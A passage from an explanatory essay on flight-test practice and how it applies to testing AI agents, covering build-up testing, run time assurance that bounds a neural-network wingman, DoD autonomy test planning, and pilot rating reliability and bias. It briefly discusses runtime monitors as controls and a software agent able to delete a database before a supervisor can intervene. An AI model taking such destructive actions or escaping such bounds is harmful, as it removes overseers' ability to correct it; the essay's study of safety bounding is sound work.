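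The difference between Gaussian and power-law errors matters most for rare events. With Gaussian errors, an error of more than four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of more than two. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to 1/x², doubling the size makes an error only four times rarer. A team that has seen only small errors in twenty flights can therefore be fairly confident about the next flight if errors are Gaussian, but much less confident if they follow the power law.

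Javorsek's slides present this contrast without measured prediction errors for either aircraft. They explain why build-up might fail in a complex system but give no estimate of how often it does.

He then turns the argument into a flowchart for deciding whether a system is suitable for flight test. The team first categorises the system's inputs and parameters so that it understands all the relevant outputs. The next step depends on whether the team can predict those outputs and whether it can bound them, that is, guarantee that they stay within certain limits.

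| Can a model based on physics predict all the outputs, exactly or with Gaussian error? | Can the team bound the outputs "with physical certainty"? | Is a rougher prediction available? | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does not arise | Does not arise | Tests, and calculates risk by expected value |
| No | Yes | Yes | Tests, and bases the risk on both the prediction and the bound |
| No | Yes | No | Tests, and bases the risk on the bound alone |
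| No | No | Does not arise | Redesigns the system or the test method until it can bound the outputs |

Expected value here is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A bound can be as simple as a metal stop that prevents the elevator from moving more than ten degrees, whatever the software commands. Javorsek therefore allows a team to test a system it cannot predict, as long as the team can limit what the system does, which gives testers of learned systems something to work on.

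### An agent that changes abruptly

A hypothetical neural-network autopilot flies a wingman into formation with a lead aircraft. Testers vary the wingman's approach angle, measured from the lead's tail, and record how close the two aircraft come before the wingman settles into position. At 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, the closest distances are 600, 590, 580 and 570 feet. At 50 degrees, the aircraft come within 90 feet of each other instead of the 560 feet the trend predicts, because at 43 degrees the network switches from passing behind the lead to crossing in front of it.

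Smaller steps would not have warned the team. With one-degree steps, it would have measured 568 feet at 42 degrees and then, say, 98 feet at 43. To allow for a drop like that, L would have to be 470 feet per degree. With a minimum distance of 500 feet, the largest safe step from 40 degrees would then be about 0.15 degrees, and going from 10 to 40 degrees would take roughly 170 points instead of four. The team would also have to repeat this for every speed, altitude and turn rate, and it would learn L only by finding the switch.

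So for an agent like this, Javorsek is right that the test points already flown are a poor guide to the next one. The general reason, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), is that machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that can consistently predict their outputs. One of the guidebook's examples is a driverless vehicle whose vision system has learned to stop for a particular shade of red, regardless of shape. Tests with ordinary stop signs would not reveal the problem, because the vehicle would pass them all.

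Comparing results to predictions has a further problem. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a handbook for Air Force testers, points out that an autonomous system receives an objective and chooses its own course of action, so unexpected behaviour is not necessarily wrong. A wingman that crosses in front of the lead might be acceptable at 2,000 feet. A mismatch in the jet's damping ratio meant that the engineers had misunderstood the aircraft and should stop, but the wingman's test card also needs a separate statement of what would be unacceptable, such as coming within 500 feet. Otherwise the team will end many harmless tests.

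### Limiting what the agent can do

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed in detail how a team might limit such a wingman in a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network would fly a specially equipped aircraft into formation with a crewed lead, with a safety pilot on board. Safety trips would disconnect the network if the aircraft left a restricted part of its envelope.

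Between the network and the controls they put run time assurance, a separate program that checks each command before the aircraft obeys it. If the network wants the command u_des, the program sends the command u that solves

minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety condition

The program passes a safe command through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe alternative. The safety conditions have to trigger a correction while the distance is still acceptable, because a wingman that is exactly at the minimum distance and closing fast has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking one.

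With this protection, the team testing the imaginary wingman wouldn't need to know that the network switches at 43 degrees. If the program enforced a distance of 500 feet, it would alter any command to cross closer than that in front of the lead, whatever the angle at which the network gave it. Livermore and Leonard call such a system a "sandbox" and add that it allows more aggressive testing, because a team sometimes learns where a system works by finding out where it fails.

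The supervisor also has time to intervene because the aircraft takes time to move, even though the network can change its output instantly. Hobbs and colleagues want the wingman to close at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the lead. From 300 feet, that leaves at least 30 seconds before a collision, compared with three seconds at 100 feet per second. A supervisor has no such interval when a software agent can delete a database with one command.

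Build-up remains part of the Have Leash plan, but each stage relies on protections that the team has already tested. The objectives begin with collision avoidance alone, then a geofence that keeps the aircraft inside the test area, then both together. The team would test these protections with a scripted controller before relying on them to restrain the network. The lead aircraft could be a computer simulation or flown by a person in a ground simulator, so the team could try out the components before putting two real aircraft close together. The team would also run every scenario in simulation before flying it.

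The analysts consider what would happen if each command or report that passes between people and machines were missing, wrong, early, late, too long or too short. This led Hobbs and colleagues to require a check, before anyone switches the network on, that the wingman is far enough from the lead and the geofence for the protections to work. That entry condition belongs on the test card. They did not settle some questions, including how much room to leave between the run time assurance limits and the safety trips. With too little room, the trips would keep ending the tests.

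The bounds can also be faulty. The Department of Defense reports a 2023 case in which experts used the same method before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The programme had already gone through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For example, the aircraft's envelope protection was inadequate, and the manoeuvre meant to ensure a safe handover from the autonomy to a human was possibly unsafe itself. The count doesn't show how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, but it is good evidence that a team should check a bound before relying on it.

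Even a perfect bound would only make the test safe. If run time assurance corrected the wingman on every approach, the wingman might complete all its test points without being able to fly the task, so the team needs to record each correction as part of the data.

### How the 2025 guidebook plans tests

The Department of Defense keeps the idea of build-up but applies it to a test's size and realism as well as its danger. Its guidebook advises teams to "start small". An autonomous system may face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and opponents, so a team can fly only a tiny fraction of them.

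A team might begin with one component, such as a target detector and its camera, and run it through many cheap simulated tests. It then drops the conditions that are hopeless or trivially easy for the component and saves its expensive, realistic tests for those in between, where the outcome is uncertain. If the realistic results contradict the simulated ones, the team repairs the flawed model or assumption and tests again. If they agree, it adds more components or widens the conditions and repeats the cycle. This is still predict-test-compare, but the team uses simulated runs to make predictions that physics can't supply.

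The guidebook sets out eight planning steps:

1. Find out what the people who depend on the results are worried about.
2. Break the system down into components or behaviours.
3. Set up a cycle of repeated testing.
4. List all the relevant inputs and outputs.
5. Allow for practical constraints, such as conditions that the team can't control.
6. Arrange how to process the data.
7. Build a matrix of test conditions.
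8. Analyse the results statistically.

Most of this would be familiar to a flight test engineer. The bigger change is that each cycle's results determine the next cycle's conditions, whereas the points on a traditional test card are fixed before take-off.

For abrupt changes, the most relevant method in the guidebook is boundary search, in which a program looks for regions where a small change in input produces a large change in output. For the wingman, the program would simulate thousands of approaches and concentrate on those near 43 degrees. The team could then fly at 41 and 45 degrees, with run time assurance on, to check that the switch also occurs in flight. With ordinary build-up, the team would have found the switch only when a test flight crossed it.

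Boundary search needs a simulation that represents the real system well enough, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. If the network responds to camera images, it may switch at 43 degrees in the simulator but at 38 in the air, where the light is different. A few flights that agree with the simulator cannot confirm the whole boundary, because it extends across every combination of speed, altitude and turn rate. The Department does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

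### Choosing manoeuvres during the flight

In *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues (2026) measured whether adaptive planning beats a fixed card in a flight simulator. They were testing an aircraft's aerodynamics, not an AI agent. Their work builds on that of Harp and colleagues, whose model learns from whatever the pilot flies.

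The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for every flight condition. It estimated the pitching behaviour of a simulated F-16. One flight instructor flew 24 sorties, eight for each of three ways of choosing manoeuvres. Every manoeuvre was a "porpoise", in which the pilot smoothly increases and then decreases the load on the aircraft at constant speed. Each sortie began with the same three manoeuvres, followed by seven more.

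The fixed card used the same seven manoeuvres every time, with peak loads rising from 2 g (twice the force of gravity) to 4 g. The two adaptive planners chose from 136 candidate manoeuvres and updated their model after each one they chose. The "greedy" planner chose the manoeuvre with the largest expected immediate reduction in uncertainty. The other planner used tree search, which simulates possible sequences of choices, to plan two manoeuvres ahead. It also factored in fuel use and changes in speed.

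| Method | Total reduction in uncertainty | Fuel used (lb) | Reduction per lb of fuel (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.342 ± 0.026 | 753 ± 64 | 4.54 ± 0.09 |
| Greedy | 0.317 ± 0.025 | 929 ± 76 | 3.41 ± 0.17 |
| Fixed card | 0.358 ± 0.051 | 1,667 ± 55 | 2.15 ± 0.31 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the eight sorties. The fixed card reduced uncertainty the most on average, though its lead over tree search is small compared with the variation between sorties. Tree search achieved nearly the same reduction with less than half the fuel. Bostock and colleagues consider the reduction per pound of fuel more relevant, since real test flights continue until the fuel or the time runs out.

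That argument is reasonable, but the fixed card was a weak baseline for fuel use. It went from Mach 0.6 up to Mach 1.0, the speed of sound, then back to 0.7, up to 1.0 again and finally down to 0.5. An engineer trying to save fuel would probably have grouped the manoeuvres by speed. The greedy planner didn't account for fuel and still used much less than the card, so accounting for fuel doesn't fully explain the gap. A fourth group of sorties, with a fixed card designed to save fuel, would show how much of the advantage came from adapting. The comparison between the two planners has a similar weakness, because tree search both looked further ahead and took fuel into account.

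The study also provides little evidence about safety. The card increased the load on the aircraft gradually, as in envelope expansion. The planners' scoring had no term for risk, so they could have chosen a 4 g manoeuvre first. This did no harm in a simulator with a list of manoeuvres the researchers had already judged flyable. In a real aircraft, a planner like this would be suitable for choosing among points the team has already cleared, but the team would need another method for deciding which points to clear.

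The method's most serious limit for evaluating AI agents is how it measures uncertainty. The reduction in the table is in the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, and Bostock and colleagues did not report how far the model's predictions were from the simulator's true values. Once the settings of a Gaussian process are fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the pilot has flown and not on what the instruments measured there. A flight at Mach 0.7 lowers the uncertainty at Mach 0.75 because the model assumes that similar conditions give similar results. That assumption is mostly sensible for the pitching of an F-16. But for the imaginary wingman, the smooth results up to 40 degrees would also lower the model's uncertainty at 45 degrees, so the planner would tend to recommend flying somewhere else.

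## Measurement studies of how far test pilots agree

Even with well-chosen test points, a pilot's rating is of limited use if another qualified pilot would have rated the same aircraft very differently. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same thing the same score. Engineers have studied the spread in pilots' ratings since at least the 1960s, but their scales, tasks and statistics differ too much to combine the results into one figure. Across the early studies, pilots disagreed least about good aircraft.

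### How far apart the ratings are

In *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, Taylor and Iliff (1969) had pilots from a group of 18 rate 19 combinations of rolling and yawing behaviour in a simulator that did not move. The pilots did not know which combination they were flying, and they used a ten-point scale with the same one-word descriptions as the older Cornell scale. The standard deviation of individual ratings, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 1.0 at the good end of the scale and 2.0 in the middle.

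A standard deviation of 2.0 is large on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve around an average of 5, about a third of pilots will give less than 3 or more than 7, so some will call an aircraft satisfactory while others call the same aircraft unacceptable. Part of this spread may come from the one-word descriptions, and part from Taylor and Iliff letting pilots change the manoeuvres.

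Gedeon (1969), in *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities*, had more raters but less control over what they did. He polled experienced glider pilots and received 532 questionnaires about 35 types of glider. Each questionnaire asked for 37 ratings on a version of Cooper's scale in which 10 was the best score. He limited his statistical analysis to five types, each with 38 to 70 questionnaires, which gave him 175 sets of ratings.

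In about 89% of these sets, the ratings were close to a binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. In another 8%, all concerning bad characteristics, the ratings split into two groups. Gedeon suggests that some pilots considered the characteristic essential while others thought it mattered little.

If the pattern is binomial and the average rating is x, individual ratings have a standard deviation of

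√((x − 1)(10 − x)) / 3

which is 1.5 in the middle of the scale and about 0.9 at ratings of 2 and 9. Gedeon then works out how far the average of j pilots is likely to be from the average of a very large group. With 90% confidence, it will be within

± 0.548 √((x − 1)(10 − x)) / √j

For an aircraft rated in the middle of the scale, this uncertainty is about 2.5 points for one pilot, 1.4 for three and 0.6 for twenty. Halving it takes four times as many pilots. Gedeon's own data fitted a slightly smaller constant of 0.5.

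He also got an unplanned measure of how consistent pilots are with themselves, because four of them filled in the questionnaire twice for some aircraft types. In more than 93% of the 348 resulting pairs of ratings, the two ratings differed by no more than one point. If those four pilots were typical, most of the spread between pilots came from lasting differences of opinion rather than carelessness. But this was a poll, not a flight test with a set task, so the pilots may have had different kinds of flying in mind.

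Tighter control of test conditions doesn't necessarily make pilots agree more. In *Handling Qualities Rating Scale* (Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto, 2024), six experienced test pilots flew emergencies from identical starting conditions in a moving simulator with the dynamics of a Boeing 777. The emergencies were an engine failure, an elevator that had lost 75% of its effectiveness, an engine stuck at half power, and icing. In the last two, the aircraft also responded late because the simulator read the pilot's stick three times a second or once a second instead of 60 times. The pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings still varied very widely, on one task from 2 to 9.

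Turazza and colleagues conclude that the method is highly subjective and ask whether it is reliable enough for certifying aircraft. Their evidence supports these doubts but doesn't settle the question. They report ranges, which depend entirely on the two most extreme pilots, and give no reliability coefficient. The simulator's stick also gave no force feedback and its platform could not tilt beyond 15 degrees, so the pilots had to judge their compensation without some of the usual cues.

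The pilots agreed much more closely when the researchers sorted their ratings into three broad categories of controllability. For example, all six pilots' ratings for one task with the damaged elevator fell in the "normal" category, though they ranged from 2 to 7. This agreement is not very reassuring, because a category that wide is too broad to be useful to a designer.

### Whether engineers may average ratings

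Calculating a standard deviation treats the steps on a rating scale as equal. Cooper and Harper accepted that their scale is only ordinal, so its steps may be unequal. The usual rules of measurement allow medians and percentiles for an ordinal scale, but not means or standard deviations.

Suppose three pilots rate one aircraft 4, 4 and 4 and another 2, 2 and 7. The second has the better (lower) mean, 3.7 against 4.0. But suppose the step from 6 to 7 is four times as large as the others, so that a 7 should count as 10. The order of the ratings has not changed, but the second aircraft's mean is now 4.7, worse than the first's. The medians are 4 and 2 in both cases, so the second aircraft has the better median either way.

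McDonnell (1968), in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities*, tried to measure the steps. He gave 64 phrases about handling to 63 people, including test pilots, engineers, psychologists and human-factors specialists. They imagined reading each phrase in a test report and marked how good the vehicle sounded on a line from "most favorable" to "least favorable". He then used the method of successive intervals, which places two phrases closer together the more often raters confuse their order. He set the ends of the scale at 1 and 9.

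| Handling qualities described as | Position on McDonnell's scale |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.00 |
| Highly desirable | 2.25 |
| Good | 3.70 |
| Fair | 5.34 |
| Poor | 7.39 |
| Bad | 7.97 |
| Very bad | 8.33 |
| Nearly uncontrollable | 9.00 |

The distance from "excellent" to "good" is 2.7, but from "poor" to "very bad" it is less than 1. People's words for degrees of badness are evidently much vaguer than their words for degrees of goodness. Some of the phrases for ratings of 7 and 8 did not come out in the intended order. McDonnell also checked whether some raters were harsher than others or used less of the line. He adjusted everyone's marks so that they agreed on the positions of "excellent" and "uncontrollable", but the disagreement about the other phrases did not shrink. He used the 1957 and 1966 scales, so his figures don't apply exactly to the 1969 wording.

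He could now estimate how much harm averaging does. If ψ is a position on his evenly spaced scale and R is the rating, a good fit to his data is

R = 0.11ψ² + 0.89

The proper procedure would be to convert each rating to ψ, average the results and convert back. Averaging the ratings directly gives an answer that is too high by 0.11σ², where σ is the standard deviation of ψ, because the average of the squares of a set of numbers exceeds the square of their average by the variance. In McDonnell's data σ was about 1, so the error is about 0.1 of a rating point.

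The best reply to those who object to averaging is that it hardly changes the answer, even though it breaks the rules. McDonnell admits that an error of 0.1 is the most favourable case, since it allows only for confusion over words. If pilots also disagree about the aircraft and σ rises to 2, the error is 0.44, which could move an aircraft's rating across a boundary.

George Cooper was not persuaded that the scale needed equal steps. In a published response quoted by Bailey and colleagues, he worried about indiscriminate calculation and wanted engineers to read the pilots' comments and find out why their ratings differed. His position conflicts less with McDonnell's than it seems to, because McDonnell's calculation shows that averaging is safe when pilots broadly agree, and Cooper was concerned about cases where they don't.

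### Three pilots and one hover

In a hypothetical test, three pilots each fly a helicopter to a marked spot and hold a hover there. They rate it 3, 4 and 6. The median is 4, the mean is 4.33, and the range is 3 points. On McDonnell's evenly spaced scale, the ratings become 4.38, 5.32 and 6.82. Their average converts back to 4.22, which is 0.11 below the direct mean.

The boundary between a satisfactory aircraft and one that warrants improvement is 3.5, and these ratings fall on both sides of it. The first pilot found the helicopter satisfactory, so a team that employed only that pilot would have passed it. The other two would ask for changes, and the median and mean are both above 3.5, which supports them. But by Gedeon's formula, the 90% limits around the mean run from about 3.0 to 5.7, so a larger group of pilots might have found the helicopter satisfactory.

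Other sets of ratings show what each statistic leaves out:

| Ratings | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 9 | 4 | 5.3 | 6 |

Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 have the same median and mean as those in the hover test, yet all three pilots want improvements. Ratings of 3, 4 and 9 also have a median of 4, even though one pilot was struggling to keep control. For a group this small, an engineer might as well report all three ratings.

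### Why the military uses three pilots

The US Army's rotorcraft standard, ADS-33, defines 23 tasks, such as a hover, a sidestep and a slalom, and requires at least three pilots to rate each one. According to Bailey and colleagues, testers average the pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings, and a mean of 3.5 or better puts the helicopter in Level 1 for that task. To meet the Level 1 requirement, the helicopter has to reach Level 1 on every task its operational role calls for.

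The US military handbook for fixed-wing aircraft recommends three to six pilots and uses the median rating instead of the mean. Ratings of 3, 3 and 6 would therefore fail a helicopter, with a mean of 4.0, but pass an aeroplane, with a median of 3. The handbook also requires that the pilots' comments mention nothing worse than "mildly unpleasant" deficiencies. This partly prevents the median from hiding a poor rating, since the pilot who gave a 6 would presumably have mentioned something worse. In the F-35 programme, the military also used comments to decide whether an unusual rating reflected the aircraft, the task or that particular evaluation. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not set a number of pilots, and its test pilots usually reach a consensus.

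Three is too few for a statistical test of small differences. McDonnell calculated that an engineer would need about 3.5R trials for each aircraft, where R is the rating, to show with 95% confidence that two aircraft differ by one rating. That is roughly 12 trials near the boundary at 3.5 and more than 20 near the one at 6.5. The calculation again allows only for confusion over words. McDonnell also could not confirm that pilots themselves treat 3.5 and 6.5 as real and stable boundaries.

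Bailey and colleagues concede that few programmes could afford enough qualified pilots for statistical significance, and suggest that anyone who wants it should "measure big differences". They also cite a 1963 experiment by Kidd and Bull in which a few pilots making long evaluations produced the same central rating as a larger group making short ones, and more useful comments. A small group is therefore defensible for finding faults, but much less so for passing an aircraft whose ratings fall close to the boundary. In 1990 Riley and Wilson proposed a flowchart for choosing the number of pilots by balancing quality against cost, which seems more sensible than always using three.

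### What adding pilots can achieve

Suppose that a group of pilots rates many aircraft, and that half of the variation in a single pilot's ratings reflects real differences between the aircraft while the other half is the pilot's own error. The reliability of one pilot's rating, r, is then 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula, which comes from the theory of mental tests, gives the reliability of the average of k pilots:

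r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5 and k = 3, this is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. Averaging three pilots' ratings keeps the real differences between aircraft but cuts the variance of the error to a third. If the real differences contribute 1 unit of variance, the error now contributes one third of a unit, and 1 divided by 1⅓ is 0.75. Six pilots would raise the reliability to 0.86, so each extra pilot helps less than the one before. The starting value of 0.5 is an illustration, not a measured figure for the Cooper-Harper scale.

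The formula holds only if the pilots are equally reliable, they are all rating the same quality, and their ratings can sensibly be averaged. The aircraft must also be about as varied as those used to obtain the original reliability figure. A set ranging from excellent to uncontrollable will give a high reliability even if pilots often differ by two points, but the same pilots will look unreliable if every aircraft is mediocre.

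The most doubtful assumption is that the pilots' errors are independent. If they all fly a simulator that does not reproduce one of the aircraft's faults, they will all miss that fault. Suppose that half of each pilot's error is common to everyone. The average of three pilots then has a reliability of 0.6 as a measure of the real aircraft, and adding more pilots could not raise it above 0.67. An engineer who looks only at the ratings would also mistake the shared error for agreement.

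### Disagreement or different flying

The Spearman-Brown formula treats every difference between pilots as error, but pilots may give different ratings because they flew differently. In the invented hover test, suppose the recordings show that the first two pilots approached the spot at 6 knots and the third at 10. The faster approach required a sharper stop, which could have exposed a late response from the aircraft that the other two pilots did not encounter.

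The team can check why the ratings differ by having the pilots swap speeds. If the third pilot gives a 4 at 6 knots and the first gives a 6 at 10 knots, they agree about the helicopter. It has a fault that appears in fast approaches, and averaging the original ratings would have hidden it. If the third pilot still gives a 6 at the slower speed, with the same measured performance as the others, the pilots probably differ about how much effort is too much.

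Bailey and colleagues describe the same effect in the landing test, where some pilots swerve towards the centreline more gently than others. A team searching for faults wants pilots to try different techniques and should expect their ratings to vary. If the team is instead checking an aircraft against a requirement, it should specify how quickly to make the correction, though Bailey and colleagues warn that a briefing alone is usually not enough to make pilots comply. They also report that teams typically repeat 10 to 20% of their evaluations, and the repeats show how much a pilot's ratings vary when the aircraft has not changed.

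Turazza and colleagues found differences both in how pilots flew and in how they judged the task. On one of the icing tasks, the pilots who adjusted the throttles often found that the aircraft handled better. On a landing approach with the damaged elevator, only one pilot reported a high workload, which the researchers attribute to how he perceived the workload rather than how he flew. On other tasks, pilots used the same technique and still gave different ratings.

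Taylor and Iliff also asked their pilots to rate the same simulated behaviour for particular roles, such as a fighter, a bomber or a supersonic airliner. These ratings were generally worse than the ones the pilots gave with no specific mission in mind. If two pilots had assumed different missions without saying so, an engineer would have seen unexplained disagreement.

Recordings remove differences in technique and conditions. In the first study in *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings*, 92 airline pilots watched videos of crews performing poorly, averagely and well in a simulator, and scored six criteria from 1 to 5 on a standard form. Flight examiners, captains and first officers still differed considerably. They were judging crews, not aircraft, so the result is weak evidence about the Cooper-Harper scale. Their task was closer to reviewing the transcript of an AI agent's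 work, where all the reviewers also see the same record and so can't attribute their disagreements to the agent behaving differently for each of them.

Pilots would still disagree somewhat even if the task were perfectly controlled. Bailey and colleagues write that different aircraft suit different pilots because pilots differ in experience, training and personal taste, citing Wilson and Riley's 1989 conference paper on the variability of Cooper-Harper ratings. Most pilots still do best with similar aircraft characteristics. They tend to disagree about aircraft that are near the boundary between good and bad, or whose behaviour changes suddenly.

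### Splitting the rating into parts

Two pilots may also disagree because a single rating combines several qualities, which they weigh differently. For *A psychometric approach to the development of a multidimensional scale*, Payne and Harris (2000) surveyed 141 test pilots, who each assessed their own aircraft in seven common manoeuvres. Using factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, they found five stable dimensions of handling qualities. Together, the five were strongly related to the pilots' Cooper-Harper ratings, but which ones mattered varied by manoeuvre. The survey could not measure agreement between pilots because they were not rating the same aircraft.

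Harris, Gautrey and colleagues (2000), in *The Cranfield aircraft handling qualities rating scale*, tested a scale with several dimensions in an engineering simulator. The scale combines ideas from the Cooper-Harper scale and NASA's Task Load Index, which has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Pilots flew in-flight refuelling and landing tasks with a range of flight control programs. Scores on the new scale correlated highly with Cooper-Harper ratings, and the new scale did better on validity, identifying the source of a problem, and test-retest reliability (how closely a rater's scores match when repeating an evaluation).

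Test-retest reliability measures whether each pilot's ratings are repeatable, not whether pilots agree with one another. Gedeon's four pilots were each very consistent in a poll where pilots often differed. The Cranfield result therefore supports using separate scores to diagnose a fault, but it doesn't show that three pilots using the new scale would agree better than three using the old one.

McDonnell had tried something similar in 1968 and given up. Two pilots rated each simulated vehicle overall and on four traits: its response, its ease of control, the demands it made on the pilot, and how much its deficiencies affected performance. All four trait ratings tended to worsen with the overall rating, and for one configuration the two pilots moved their ratings of the demands in opposite directions. He concluded that the traits had no apparent value for locating faults. Two pilots are too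 few to rule out the idea, and the Cranfield researchers chose their dimensions from the answers of 141 pilots. But McDonnell's result is a warning to anyone designing a scale for AI agents, because raters can score several traits and still report only their overall opinion.

### Weighting experts by their record

The military procedures give every pilot an equal vote. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, gives more weight to experts who have done well on questions with known answers. Risk analysts use it to combine estimates of uncertain quantities, such as how often a component will fail.

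For each quantity, an expert gives three values: a low value that the expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the expert thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are tests whose answers the analyst knows and the expert does not. If the expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value.

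With 20 test questions, the ideal counts are therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose one pilot's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 and another's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.83 for the first pilot and 0.0001 for the second. The second pilot was far too confident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. An expert could avoid overconfidence by giving very wide ranges, so the model multiplies the calibration score by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off.

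The model would suit the predictions on a test card. Before a flight, each engineer and pilot could give a range for the damping ratio, which could later be checked against the instrument data. After enough flights, the team would know whose predictions deserved more weight when deciding how large the next step should be.

It is much less suited to handling ratings, because no instrument can show that the helicopter in the hover test was really a 4. The team could ask the three pilots to estimate how far they had drifted from the spot, which can be measured, but the pilot who judges distance best may not be the best judge of whether a workload is tolerable. The team could also test the pilots on older aircraft with well-established ratings. This would reward them for agreeing with earlier pilots, even though the pilot who gave the hover a 6 may have been the only one to notice the fault.

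## Biases test pilots bring, and how test teams limit them

When pilots' ratings differ widely, an engineer knows to look for an explanation. Turazza and colleagues, for example, recorded ratings from 2 to 9 for one task. An error that all the pilots share doesn't produce this kind of disagreement, so the engineer has to compare the ratings with other kinds of evidence to detect it.

Researchers who study the grading of airline crews compare graders' scores with a "referent", the score that the designers of the grading criteria consider correct. In *Assessment of IE Reliability*, the grades of 28 instructors and evaluators had an average correlation of 0.38 with one another and 0.47 with the referent, where 1 is perfect. If the graders' errors had been unrelated, the correlation between two graders should have been only about 0.47 × 0.47, or 0.22. The graders therefore probably shared some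 errors, unless the designers were wrong.

Nobody knows an aircraft's true handling rating, so a pilot's rating can't be checked against it. Flight testers' knowledge of their shared errors comes mostly from professional experience and a few cases, with very little from experiments.

### Comparison with aircraft flown before

Pilots using the Cooper-Harper scale are supposed to rate an aircraft against the demands of the task, not against other aircraft. According to Rotor & Wing's *Flight-Test Icon Takes Last Flight*, an obituary of Robert Harper, pilots unconsciously compare aircraft anyway. Bailey and colleagues also find that pilots keep making this comparison. For example, pilots hesitate to give a 1 in case a better aircraft comes along later, so Bailey and colleagues want briefers to explain that a 1 does not mean the best aircraft possible.

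The problem is worse for pilots who have flown only one or two types. Harper and Cooper explain that they may not realise how good handling can be. They expect even the best aircraft to be demanding, and they blame themselves when something goes wrong, because they have been trained to adapt to whatever aircraft they are given. Three pilots who had flown only a sluggish transport might all rate a slightly less sluggish one a 3, and the team could not detect their shared bias by comparing their ratings.

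All of this comes from professional experience, but an experiment would be simple to run. Half the pilots would first fly a poor aircraft and half a good one, and then everyone would rate the same third aircraft. The difference between the two groups' ratings would measure the bias.

### Skill that hides a deficiency

The scale depends on pilots noticing how much they compensate for an aircraft's faults. The opinion article *How Compensation in Test and Evaluation Affects Aircraft Acquisition* (Alford, 2004) argues that even test pilots may not be able to do this.

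Alford, an Air Force test pilot, was the first of three to fly in a 1998 simulator study at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. The researchers used 18 versions of an aircraft's handling, some deliberately bad, to test whether the simulator's results matched those of earlier flights. The simulator's motion system was not ready when Alford arrived, so he flew a full set of runs without it and found some versions impossible to control. A few days later, with the motion on, he could usually stop an oscillation by easing off slightly, and he had to force himself to let one continue. He later heard that the pilots had lost control less often than the researchers expected.

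These observations don't establish his conclusion. They were made during a departure from the test plan, and since he flew the motionless runs first, practice may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also suspected that the pilots were anticipating the oscillations. More importantly, Alford does not report any ratings, and evidence of hidden compensation would be a good rating for a bad design. A pilot who keeps a terrible aircraft under control but gives it a poor rating of 8 has recognised the compensation.

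Alford's account of the C-17 transport comes closer to that. The aircraft rolled faster than pilots expect of such a heavy plane, which caused oscillations on the approach to landing. Test pilots who had flown it for a while did not consider the roll rate a problem. Newcomers generally complained, but they soon learned to compensate. When one newcomer complained officially, the programme blamed the pilot and left the controls alone. It fixed the fault only after operational pilots reported it as a deficiency during operational testing.

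Alford describes only one case, and briefly, but in it a group of ordinary users reached a different verdict from the experts. Adding more test pilots might not have helped, because each new one also adapted. Alford recommends that test pilots keep flying many different aircraft, including some known to be bad, so that they remember what compensation feels like.

### Expectations, boundaries and loyalty

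An engineer can bias a rating before the flight by telling the pilot too much. Suppose the engineer says that the aircraft's pitching motion is heavily damped, and the nose then oscillates as the pilot tries to hold it on a target. According to Harper and Cooper, the pilot may blame poor technique and play down the oscillation. The briefing would then have discouraged the pilot from reporting a real fault, since even a well-damped aircraft can oscillate when a pilot is correcting its movements. Harper and Cooper base this on the views of experienced evaluation pilots, many of whom strongly object to knowing the aircraft's figures. They don't cite a comparison of briefed and unbriefed pilots.

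The evidence that pilots are reluctant to cross an acceptance boundary also comes from professional experience. Harper and Cooper give no figures for how often pilots avoid a decision with a half rating such as 3½. A test centre could check whether its own records contain more ratings of 3½ and 6½ than of 4½ and 5½, as they should if pilots hesitate mainly at the boundaries. It would be harder to detect a pilot who gives a 6 because a 7 would oblige the manufacturer to redesign the controls. Several pilots under the same pressure might all do this, and their ratings would agree.

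Pilots may also have personal reasons to rate an aircraft generously. Harper and Cooper mention pilots who favour a particular design, who are competing to fly a mission and don't want to draw attention to their difficulties, or who want to look skilled. From experience, they consider such cases rare, but this is hard to check because a pilot who has inflated a rating is unlikely to say so.

Managers can add to the pressure, as the C-17 programme did when it blamed the pilot. Bailey and colleagues call the failure to search deliberately for handling problems one of the worst failings in aircraft programmes. They explain that the search makes little sense to managers, who see a team that should be building a good vehicle looking for reasons it might fail.

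### How test pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS

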